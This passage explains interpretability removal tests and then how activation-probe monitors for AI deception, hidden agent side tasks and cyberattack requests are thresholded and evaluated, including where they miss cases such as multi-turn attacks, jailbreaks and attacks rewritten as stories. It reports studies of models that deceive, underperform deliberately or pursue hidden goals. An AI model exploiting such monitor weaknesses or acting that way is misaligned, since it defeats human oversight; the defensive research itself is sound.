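1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its direction as well.
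4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

With more than two classes, each round can remove several directions. The researcher then deletes all the collected directions from the running model and checks how much more damage this does than deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. The table shows some of Jiang's results, where loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears.

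| Task and model | Directions removed (average) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Rearrangements, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
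| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

On parity and rearrangements, Jiang's main text puts the loss from ablating one direction at 0 to 4.9%, which would suggest that the small models barely used the information. Removing the whole subspace reversed that conclusion. (An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for single directions in two of the parity models, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.)

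The reversal for parity and rearrangements is also less surprising because, in the small models, Jiang nearly always removed the directions at the last layer, after which the network does little except turn the activation into an answer. If no linear probe can find the answer there, a linear output step is unlikely to find it either. The bracket result with 32 directions is more informative because that removal came after the first of four layers. In one Mamba run, however, the model solved parity as well as before after 23 directions were removed, even though a refitted probe was close to chance. The probe may have missed information that the output step could still use.

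Jiang fine-tuned the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M for these tasks. The removals from these two models were mostly incomplete, and refitted parity probes still averaged 54% and 64% accuracy, respectively. The losses also varied widely between runs. No model in these removal tests had more than 160 million parameters, and each was trained to output the property that Jiang removed. It is much less obvious that a large language model needs a representation of, say, deception to produce its answers.

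### Where removal does the most damage

Ablation results also differ from probing results on where in a model a property matters. On the bracket task, Jiang ablated one probe direction at a time at every layer of the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there (%) | Layer with the largest loss | Loss there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
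| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

In all three models, the most damaging ablation came well before the layer with the best probe. In the Mamba model, testing only the layer with the best probe would have shown almost no effect. However, the sweep used single-direction ablation, so it shows where the model is sensitive to one direction, not where it needs the information. The best layer in Pythia-160M also had only a narrow lead, because the probes were near their ceiling from layer 6 onwards.

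### Amnesic probing and general damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of combining this kind of removal with a test of behaviour. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed word prediction. For example, a probe detected with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%.

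Elazar and colleagues used two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains the final step, because performance should recover if only that property is missing. Recovery is weak evidence of this. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, so the labels and retraining must have helped in ways that could hide other damage.

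The control with random directions matters most when the method removes many directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with three removal methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all the others. The table gives word-prediction accuracy for detailed parts of speech (45 classes). The unmodified model scores 94.1%.

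| Experiment | Projections | Accuracy after removal (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, original | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Nullspace projection, repeated | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so 765 projections leave almost nothing. In the repeated experiment, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the result was no longer evidence that the model needs part-of-speech information. The two gentler methods provide that evidence, but they suggest a much smaller effect than the original accuracy of 12.3% did.

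Random directions can also be too weak a control. Deleting 96 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, a quarter of any signal's squared length, so a strong signal is still detectable at about half its original length, whereas targeted removal may completely delete a different signal that happens to correlate with the label. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) adds controls in which the removal procedure is given shuffled labels or random noise. Removing an unrelated property that is equally easy to decode would be an even stricter control.

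### How LEACE makes a smaller change

LEACE is the smallest edit that makes the class means equal. The general procedure in *LEACE* (2023) rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, removes the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For a property with two classes, it reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)]δ,

where μ is the mean of all activations, δ the difference in means and w the discriminant. LEACE therefore measures each activation with the best linear detector and corrects it along the difference in means.

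The earlier example with correlated noise shows why this is better than repeatedly removing probe directions. There δ = (1, 0), the two entries have a within-class correlation of 0.9, and the discriminant is (0.74, −0.67). If we ablate the discriminant, a refitted probe still has an AUROC of 0.63, because part of δ remains. A second round of nullspace projection deletes the entire activation, because it removes the only direction left.

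Setting the first entry to its mean of 0.5 makes the class means equal in one step, with a mean squared change of 1.25. LEACE instead sets the first entry to the value predicted from the second, which is 0.5 + 0.9 × the second entry. This also makes the class means equal, but the mean squared change is only 0.44 because it keeps the noise that the two entries share. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE is the same as ordinary ablation of the steering direction if the activations have mean zero and their entries are uncorrelated with variance 1.

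Jiang's refit results therefore count against ablating a probe's direction, but not against removing a single direction in general. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class property such as parity. Nullspace projection, by contrast, removed an average of 66 to 100 directions from the small parity models. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), removing one direction optimised for erasure lowered the AUROC of probes for correct answers to about 0.5 in all five models, while 32 rounds of nullspace projection left it between 0.58 and 0.75. That test measured only whether probes could detect correctness, not whether the models' answers changed.

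The AUROC can stay above 0.5 even when the positive and negative examples have the same mean readout. Suppose nine positive examples have a readout of 1 and one has −9, while nine negative examples have −1 and one has 9. Both means are zero, but the AUROC is 0.81. A refit check should therefore include the new probe's AUROC as well as its loss.

Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from seven language models, fitting the removal at each layer after applying it at the earlier ones. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between entries raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

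### Nonlinear copies and recovery in later layers

All these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. Suppose positive examples have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative ones (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the activations unchanged. But multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, and a later layer could learn a similar computation.

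Ravfogel and colleagues found this kind of residue in word vectors. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

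Later layers can also make the information linearly readable again. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE lowered the R² of a refitted probe for an object's spatial extent from 0.903 to almost zero, but after the next attention step, spatial extent was nearly as readable as before the removal. If a model performs normally after such a removal, it may have rebuilt the information and used it. Researchers should repeat the refit check at later layers and remove the information there too if it returns.

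### Backup pathways

A model may also have several components that can do the same job. Suppose it gives the right answer if either of two components works. Ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both causes failure. Testing them one at a time would suggest that the model needs neither.

Some backups become active only after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which ablating one attention layer makes another compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families when they ablated single attention heads. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

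Part of the compensation seen after an ablation comes from normalisation, the step that rescales an activation before the model uses it. If the activation is (3, 4), dividing by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Ablating the first entry by setting it to zero gives (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1). The second entry's contribution rises from 0.8 to 1 although no other component has changed its output.

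To look for backup pathways, researchers can ablate the suspected pathways separately and together. If the performance drop from ablating them together is much larger than the sum of the separate drops, the pathways probably compensate for each other. This test covers only the pathways researchers have thought to ablate, so a null result can't rule out other backups.

### What removal adds to steering

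Unlike steering, removal tests whether the model relies on information already present in ordinary activations. The two can give different results. In the two-entry example of the subspace illusion, steering along v = (0.71, 0.71) changes the output. Ablating v also changes it, because (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the second entry sets the output. LEACE changes only the first entry, because the second doesn't vary with the property, so the output correctly stays the same.

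The refit check determines how to interpret a removal result:

| | Model does worse | Model does as well as before |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe at chance | The model probably needed the removed information, if control removals do little damage | The model didn't need the linear information at this layer, or used a nonlinear copy, a rebuilt one or a backup |
| Refitted probe recovers | The model is sensitive to the removed direction | The test says little about need |

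Removal can't replace steering, because it doesn't show which way the behaviour would move if the readout rose. A researcher who claims that a model normally uses a representation to produce a behaviour should have evidence from both removal and steering. They should also test the same activations at the same layer, since Jiang found that standard software can return an activation that has been processed differently from the one an ablation changes.

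A monitor that only raises an alarm needs neither a steering test nor a removal test, because its readout only has to accompany the behaviour reliably. A system that also intervenes needs causal evidence, and the test should match the intervention. Steering is the right test if the system pushes activations along a direction, and removal is the right test if it deletes that direction.

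## Error rates and alarm thresholds for rare events

AUROC does not show whether an alarm is usable, because it does not give the number of real cases or the number of harmless ones that score above the monitor's threshold.

### One readout at three thresholds

Suppose a deception readout has an AUROC of 0.98 and its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 2.90 for real deception. The difference of 2.90 is the d-prime that corresponds to this AUROC. At a threshold t, the false-positive rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the true-positive rate, or detection rate, is Φ(2.90 − t).

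Suppose also that one case in 10,000 is real (the base rate), so a million cases include 100 real ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 72% | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 43% | 43 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 21% | 21 | 100 | 17% |

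With the threshold at 2.33, reviewers would have to read about 140 alarms for every real case they found. If the threshold were raised until half the alarms were correct, the monitor would miss about 92% of the real cases.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If one case in 100 were real, 42% of the alarms at a 1% false-positive rate would be correct, instead of 0.7%. Precision would be 99% on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of real and harmless cases, so precision measured on such a set is nearly meaningless for a rare event.

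Accuracy is no better a guide, since it would rank a monitor that never raises an alarm above all three thresholds.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that detected nothing at a 1% false-positive rate and everything just above it would have an AUROC of 0.99. Researchers who want to know whether an alarm is usable therefore report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

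Real detection rates can be higher or lower than the bell curves predict. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. The average AUROC on six outside datasets was just above 0.91. At that AUROC, the bell curves predict a detection rate of about 33% at a 1% false positive rate. Their best probe reached 43%, and the best language model they tested as a monitor reached 55%. On agent tasks, *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught only 18.9% of falsifications at a 1% false positive rate, where the bell curves predict 71%.

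The probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, then retrained it specifically for false-positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms became rarer. A version aimed at 5% lowered detection from 72% to 57%, so the retraining is not a dependable way to build a better monitor.

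### False alarms add up over tokens

A probe can score every token of a reply, and each token is another chance for a false alarm. If each of n tokens has a false-positive rate of p and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent across tokens, even a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token would flag at least one token in about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token replies.

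Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so their false alarms tend to come together. Gao notes that without any assumption about dependence, the chance of flagging a harmless reply lies between p and np. Here that chance is 0.01% if the tokens always trigger together and 10% if no two ever do. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, a reply with 0.1 false alarms on average has 0.005 runs, so only about 0.5% of harmless replies are flagged. The per-token rate is the same in all these cases, so researchers have to measure false alarms on whole replies.

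The right unit for measuring false positives can be larger than a reply. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) finds that an agent's flagged calls cluster within episodes and sets a separate threshold for halting an episode. If an alarm interrupts a whole task, the false-positive rate should be the share of harmless tasks interrupted.

### Mean, maximum and attention pooling

Pooling combines a reply's token scores into one score. Mean pooling averages them, and maximum pooling takes the highest. The two methods suit different signals, as we can see by applying both to replies of 1,000 independent tokens. Harmless tokens have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we set each method's threshold to flag 1% of harmless replies.

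| Signal in the reply | Detection rate, mean | Detection rate, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token raised by 2.9 | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| 10 tokens raised by 2.9 | 8% | 60% |
| 50 tokens raised by 2.9 | 99% | 99% |
| All 1,000 tokens raised by 0.2 | Almost 100% | 2.4% |

The mean dilutes a short signal, while the maximum ignores a weak one that runs through the whole reply.

Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. With learned vectors q and v, the score is

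Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ).

If three tokens have readouts v·h of 0, 0 and 3, the mean readout is 1 and the maximum is 3. If q·h is 0, 0 and 2 for these tokens, the softmax weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the score is 2.36. With q = 0, the weights are equal and the score is the mean.

The weights have to sum to 1, so a short signal in a very long text can still get too little weight to be detected. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes and chose the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, in which code surrounded the request. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

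| Pooling | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of several maxima | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Probes that used the maximum token score found every attack but flagged nearly half the harmless prompts, as we would expect when a threshold chosen on short prompts is applied to much longer ones. Averaging scores within short windows and then taking the highest average avoided most missed attacks and most false alarms. The mean probe was linear, whereas the others first passed each activation through a small neural network, so the results can't be attributed to pooling alone.

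McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite ranking for high-stakes conversations. Mean and attention pooling did well, and the maximum and the highest windowed average did worse. This is probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, whereas an attack request can be a single sentence.

Requiring several flagged tokens in a row is another way to suppress isolated false alarms. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested runs of 1, 16 and 64 tokens, resetting the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. Longer runs allowed a lower threshold, but the first alarm came no earlier because it could be raised only after the full run had been flagged.

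### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Suppose a threshold flags none of n independent harmless examples. If its true false-positive rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that probability must be at most 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| False-positive rate to rule out | Harmless examples needed, with no false alarm |
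|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe's false-alarm rate is below a small rate p takes about 3/p harmless examples with no false alarms. The same number is enough if the researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among those examples and triggers an alarm only above it. A single extreme example can then push the threshold so high that the probe misses many of the events it should detect. Allowing one false alarm among the examples avoids this, but increases the number needed for a 0.1% limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

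The examples have to be independent. Ten versions of one prompt, or 1,000 tokens of one reply, may count for little more than one example. In one benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates. Even a 10% limit needs 29, so Gao set no threshold.

The conversations used to set the threshold also have to be harmless. Unlabelled conversations are the easiest source, but at a base rate of one in 10,000, a set of 30,000 contains about three real cases. A threshold with a 0.01% false-positive rate would flag about three of the harmless conversations. The real cases would be among the highest scores and could make the threshold much too high, so someone should read the highest-scoring conversations before setting it.

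Estimating the detection rate requires real cases too. With 100 of them, an estimate of 43% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### A threshold set on ordinary chat

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and averaged its score over the tokens of each reply. Their harmless examples were replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests unrelated to deception, and they aimed for a threshold that would flag 1% of them. They reported AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 on several deception datasets, and a detection rate of 96% at this threshold for deceptive replies in a role-playing dataset.

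The AUROCs compare deceptive replies with honest replies from the same dataset, while the detection rate uses a threshold that flags 1% of everyday chat replies. If chat is easier to tell from deception than those honest replies are, the detection rate will be higher than the AUROCs suggest. But honest replies in situations that resemble deception might set off the alarm far more than 1% of the time.

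Cooney could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all the chat replies, instead of averaging the scores within each reply and taking the 99th percentile of those averages. With the threshold set on averages, the detection rate on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

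It isn't obvious why the correction lowered detection. Single tokens usually vary more than averages, which would make the pooled threshold too strict, so correcting it should have raised detection. Uneven reply lengths could explain the drop. Suppose 98 replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two replies have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. A threshold just above 0 flags only 0.1% of the tokens but 2% of the replies.

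A strict threshold can also make a probe look worse than it is. When Cooney tested the same kind of probe on models trained to hide a belief, its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75. Under the bell curves, a probe with that AUROC would detect 9% of cases at 1% false positives, giving a balanced accuracy of about 0.54. Applying a 1% threshold to a weak signal could therefore explain most of the low balanced accuracy, so the 0.52 isn't evidence that the signal had disappeared.

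### Ranking and calibration

AUROC and detection rates depend only on how a probe ranks cases, not on whether its probabilities are calibrated. If a probe is calibrated, 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are real. Doubling every log-odds score would leave the ranking unchanged but move the probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

Training on equal numbers of real and harmless cases ruins calibration for rare events. In the worked example, the log-odds that a case with readout x is real are

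2.90x − 4.22 + ln(π / (1 − π)),

where π is the base rate. With balanced training data the last term is zero, and a readout of 3.72 gives a probability of 99.9%. At a base rate of one in 10,000 the last term is −9.21, and the same readout gives 6.7%. (The 17% precision at this threshold is higher because it includes all the cases further above it.) Subtracting 9.21 from every score would correct the probabilities without changing the ranking, but only someone who knows the base rate can do this.

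The expected calibration error is computed by sorting cases into bins by predicted probability and averaging the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports an error of 0.093 for a monitor that reads a model's activations. For rare events, even a useless monitor can have a low error. At our base rate, a monitor that gives every case a probability of zero has an error of only 0.0001.

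In a summary of their study, McKenzie and colleagues say their probes consistently underestimated the stakes. They consider this acceptable for a filter but not for decisions that affect users directly. A filter needs only a threshold, which can be set on any scale. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability or weighs it against the consequences of an error.

### What a miss costs and what an alarm does

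If P is the probability that a case is real, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm, then an alarm is worth raising when

P × M > (1 − P) × F.

The response to an alarm affects both costs. An unnecessary log entry does almost no harm, an unnecessary review takes up someone's time, and an unnecessary block leaves a user without an answer. M should include only the harm that the response could have prevented, so M is zero when the response is a log entry that nobody reads. The table applies the rule to the worked example, using invented costs.

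| Response | M / F | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 10,000 | 7.3% | 93% | 73,000 |
| Review | 100 | 0.12% | 45% | 1,200 |
| Block | 10 | 0.006% | 18% | 64 |

A readout that is nearly useless for deciding what to block could still be useful for deciding what to log. For their probes, McKenzie and colleagues consider 43% detection at a 1% false-positive rate too low for a monitor whose mistakes reach users, but say that false-positive rates of 20 to 40% could be acceptable if an alarm only triggers further analysis.

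Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Because the weights apply to rates and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack can count for more than one false alarm on ordinary traffic, even though the miss rate has a tenth of the weight. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as each such false alarm.

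Operators who can't estimate the harm of a miss can instead limit false alarms to the number they can review. A team that can review 100 cases per million has to work near the 0.01% threshold, however harmful a miss would be.

### Passing cases to a costlier check

A second check can relax that limit. Suppose the probe uses its 1% threshold and passes about 10,000 of a million cases to a language model, which flags 90% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 65 real cases with 100 false alarms, while the probe alone would catch 21 with the same number of false alarms. The language model reads only 1% of the cases, and the probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of a comparable language-model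 monitor.

The assumption of independence is optimistic because the probe and the language model might both wrongly flag a harmless story about fraud. If the language model wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless cases it received, it would raise 1,000 false alarms and precision would fall from 39% to 6%. Evaluators therefore have to measure the second check's error rates on cases that the probe has already flagged.

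Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. They clear prompts below the lower one, flag prompts above the upper one, and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations closest to the median probe score to a second monitor and averaged the two monitors' scores. This worked on their data, where half the conversations were high-stakes and the median therefore lay near the boundary between the classes. In traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is a real case, a conversation at the median is almost certainly harmless, so the second monitor should receive the highest-scoring conversations.

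A second check can't catch a real case that the probe doesn't flag. At the 1% threshold, the probe in the worked example misses 28 of the 100 real cases. Loosening the threshold to 10% would reduce the misses to 5, but the language model would have to read about 100,000 cases per million instead of 10,000.

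## Whether a monitor still works on new data and changed models

A developer fits a probe and sets its threshold on one collection of texts. The monitor then runs on texts from other sources, often in a later version of the model. After such a shift, real cases can stop scoring reliably above harmless ones. The shift can also move all the scores together, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place.

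### Broken rankings and misplaced thresholds

The earlier readout has an AUROC of 0.98. Its mean score is 0 for harmless cases and 2.90 for real ones, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless cases. The table shows what happens if a distribution shift moves the means. The last column gives the detection rate after the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of the new harmless cases.

| Shift | AUROC | False-positive rate, old threshold | Detection rate, old threshold | Detection rate, new threshold |
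|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 72% | 72% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 94% | 72% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 33% | 72% |
| Mean of real cases falls to 1 | 0.76 | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Mean of harmless cases rises to 2 | 0.74 | 37% | 72% | 8% |

If all scores shift by the same amount, a new threshold fully restores the monitor's performance. The developer can set it using only harmless examples from the new source, which are usually plentiful. No threshold can restore the original performance when the scores of the two classes move closer together, so the developer needs a better probe, and training one usually requires real harmful examples from the new source. A shift can even reverse the ranking of the two classes, although an AUROC below 0.5 may instead mean that the probe learned an aliased property.

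Counting alarms won't reveal a shift that lowers only the real cases' scores. If one case in 10,000 is real, a million cases would produce about 10,070 alarms before the shift and 63 fewer after it. That drop is smaller than the ordinary random variation, but the monitor would catch only 9 real cases instead of 72. Developers can check for this failure by regularly running the monitor on known real cases, provided that these resemble the ones they worry about.

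To test for both problems in advance, researchers can hold out whole datasets and freeze the monitor, including the probe's weights, the layer, the pooling method and the threshold. On each held-out dataset, they should report the AUROC, both error rates at the frozen threshold, and the detection rate after resetting the threshold. Any drop in performance that disappears after the reset came from the threshold, and the rest came from how the probe ranks examples.

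An AUROC averaged over datasets can't replace a test at the frozen threshold, because a monitor with a single threshold has to handle all of the datasets. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on each of two datasets, but all scores in the second are 3 points higher. The average is 0.98, but the AUROC for the pooled cases is only 0.86, because real cases in the first dataset score about the same as harmless ones in the second.

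The number of held-out datasets also limits what we can conclude about new ones, however many examples each contains. If a monitor works on all six held-out datasets, the calculation used for harmless examples without a false alarm rules out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 39% on new datasets. Even this bound assumes that the six are a random sample of the settings the monitor will meet, which is rarely true.

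### Cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues came close to this design with their probes for cyberattack requests. They chose thresholds on validation data and kept them fixed for the test. The harmless validation prompts included no coding requests, while the ordinary harmless test prompts were all coding requests. The test also added two kinds of short attack that were absent from the validation data. In one, they applied known jailbreaks (alterations meant to get past a model's safety training) to the short test attacks, and in the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories.

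The table compares a linear probe that averages over tokens, the probe that takes the highest attention average over any 10 tokens, and a language model that reads the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Test prompts | Similar prompts in training | Linear probe | Windowed attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | Yes | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
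| Jailbroken attacks missed | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | No | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | Yes | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Multi-turn harmless security conversations flagged | Yes | 8.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

Multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become malicious over several exchanges. Although the training data included such attacks, the windowed probe missed three times as many of them as short attacks. A higher threshold would also have reduced false alarms on harmless conversations, but they didn't fall, so the probe seems to rank multi-turn conversations less well. The apparent rise in false alarms is much less certain because there were probably only 61 of these conversations, as every percentage reported for them is a multiple of 1/61.

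The same probe missed fewer attacks after a jailbreak was applied than before, even though its training data contained no jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the test included no harmless prompts with the same alterations, so a probe that flagged every strangely altered prompt would do just as well. Catching more jailbreaks can also mean flagging many more harmless prompts. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the linear probe's average over tokens with the peak of a running average, it missed 3.0% of jailbreaks instead of 70.5%, but flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations instead of 8.2%.

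Kramár and colleagues compare methods by a weighted error, which was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.64% for the windowed probe, 3.71% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 6.18% for the linear probe. One variant of the windowed probe scored 2.50%, slightly behind Flash and Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide enough that the order of the leaders is uncertain. The safer conclusion is that the best probes come close to a good language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

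The probe's design affected test error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the best validation score. This lowered test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run. A typical run of the best design had a test error 3.9 points lower than a typical run of the linear probe. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked well, with an error of 2.38%, but required 22 times the resources.

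### From synthetic examples to real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote, then tested them on six outside datasets that included medical notes and conversations about mental health. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any language model they tested. The probes had therefore lost a good deal of accuracy on the new data, and a few labelled examples from the target dataset recovered much of it.

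Half of those added examples were high-stakes, so even the smallest set needed 16 high-stakes examples. These are easy to find among medical conversations, but if only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, a developer would have to search about 160,000 to find 16. The AUROC of 0.97 also applies only to settings represented in the probe's training examples, so 0.91 is the more relevant figure for an unfamiliar setting.

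Even 0.91 may be optimistic, because McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with ambiguous stakes from the test data. Their detection rate of 43% at a 1% false-positive rate also applies only if someone has set the threshold on the new data. In hand-written tests, the probe flagged a sentence about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, even though the researchers had removed training examples that a word-count classifier could label too easily. Jokes about serious topics lowered the probe's score.

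*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (2026) divides misbehaviour into 18 smaller "misalignment indicators" and trains linear probes to detect them in generated multi-turn conversations. It then uses the probes to detect five behaviours, such as strategic deception and deliberate underperformance. On benchmarks unlike the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as a strong language-model judge, and they raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations.

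The idea is plausible because different kinds of misbehaviour may share indicators, so existing probes could detect a new kind. Showing that the division into indicators is what helps would require comparing it with a single probe per behaviour trained on the same conversations. An AUROC of 0.935 is less impressive for an alarm than it sounds, because under the bell-curve assumption it corresponds to a detection rate of about 43% at 1% false positives.

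### Falsehood probes in agent tasks

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a larger shift, from mostly artificial conversations to agents carrying out computer tasks. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labeled for whether the assistant knowingly states a falsehood. The agent runs came from two test collections, SHADE-Arena (700 runs) and BashArena (3,140 runs). In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. After each tool call, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

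The probe had to flag every step from the agent's first side-task action onwards. Earlier steps in the same runs counted as harmless, as did every step in honest runs. The earlier steps are a useful control because a probe that only detected the instruction to pursue a side task would flag them too.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each of the three largest agents flagged more side-task steps than either Kimi K3, a large open-weights model, or the agent's own model did when reading the transcript. The probe also flagged more than the agent's self-report, measured by how much more likely the agent was to admit misbehaviour than to deny it when asked. The lead over Kimi K3 was largest for Qwen3.5-397B, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

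Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on the harmless test steps, rather than fixing it before the test. The probe's lead therefore shows that it ranked cases better near the top, but not that a threshold chosen beforehand would have held. The researchers also used a more specific question on BashArena because a general one caused false alarms in long runs, so a developer who had kept the question from SHADE-Arena would have had a worse monitor.

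The comparison with Kimi K3 also gives the probes an advantage. Kimi K3 had no access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probes used activations the agent produced with the instruction to pursue the side task in its context. An agent that acquired its goal in training might have no such instruction for a probe to rely on.

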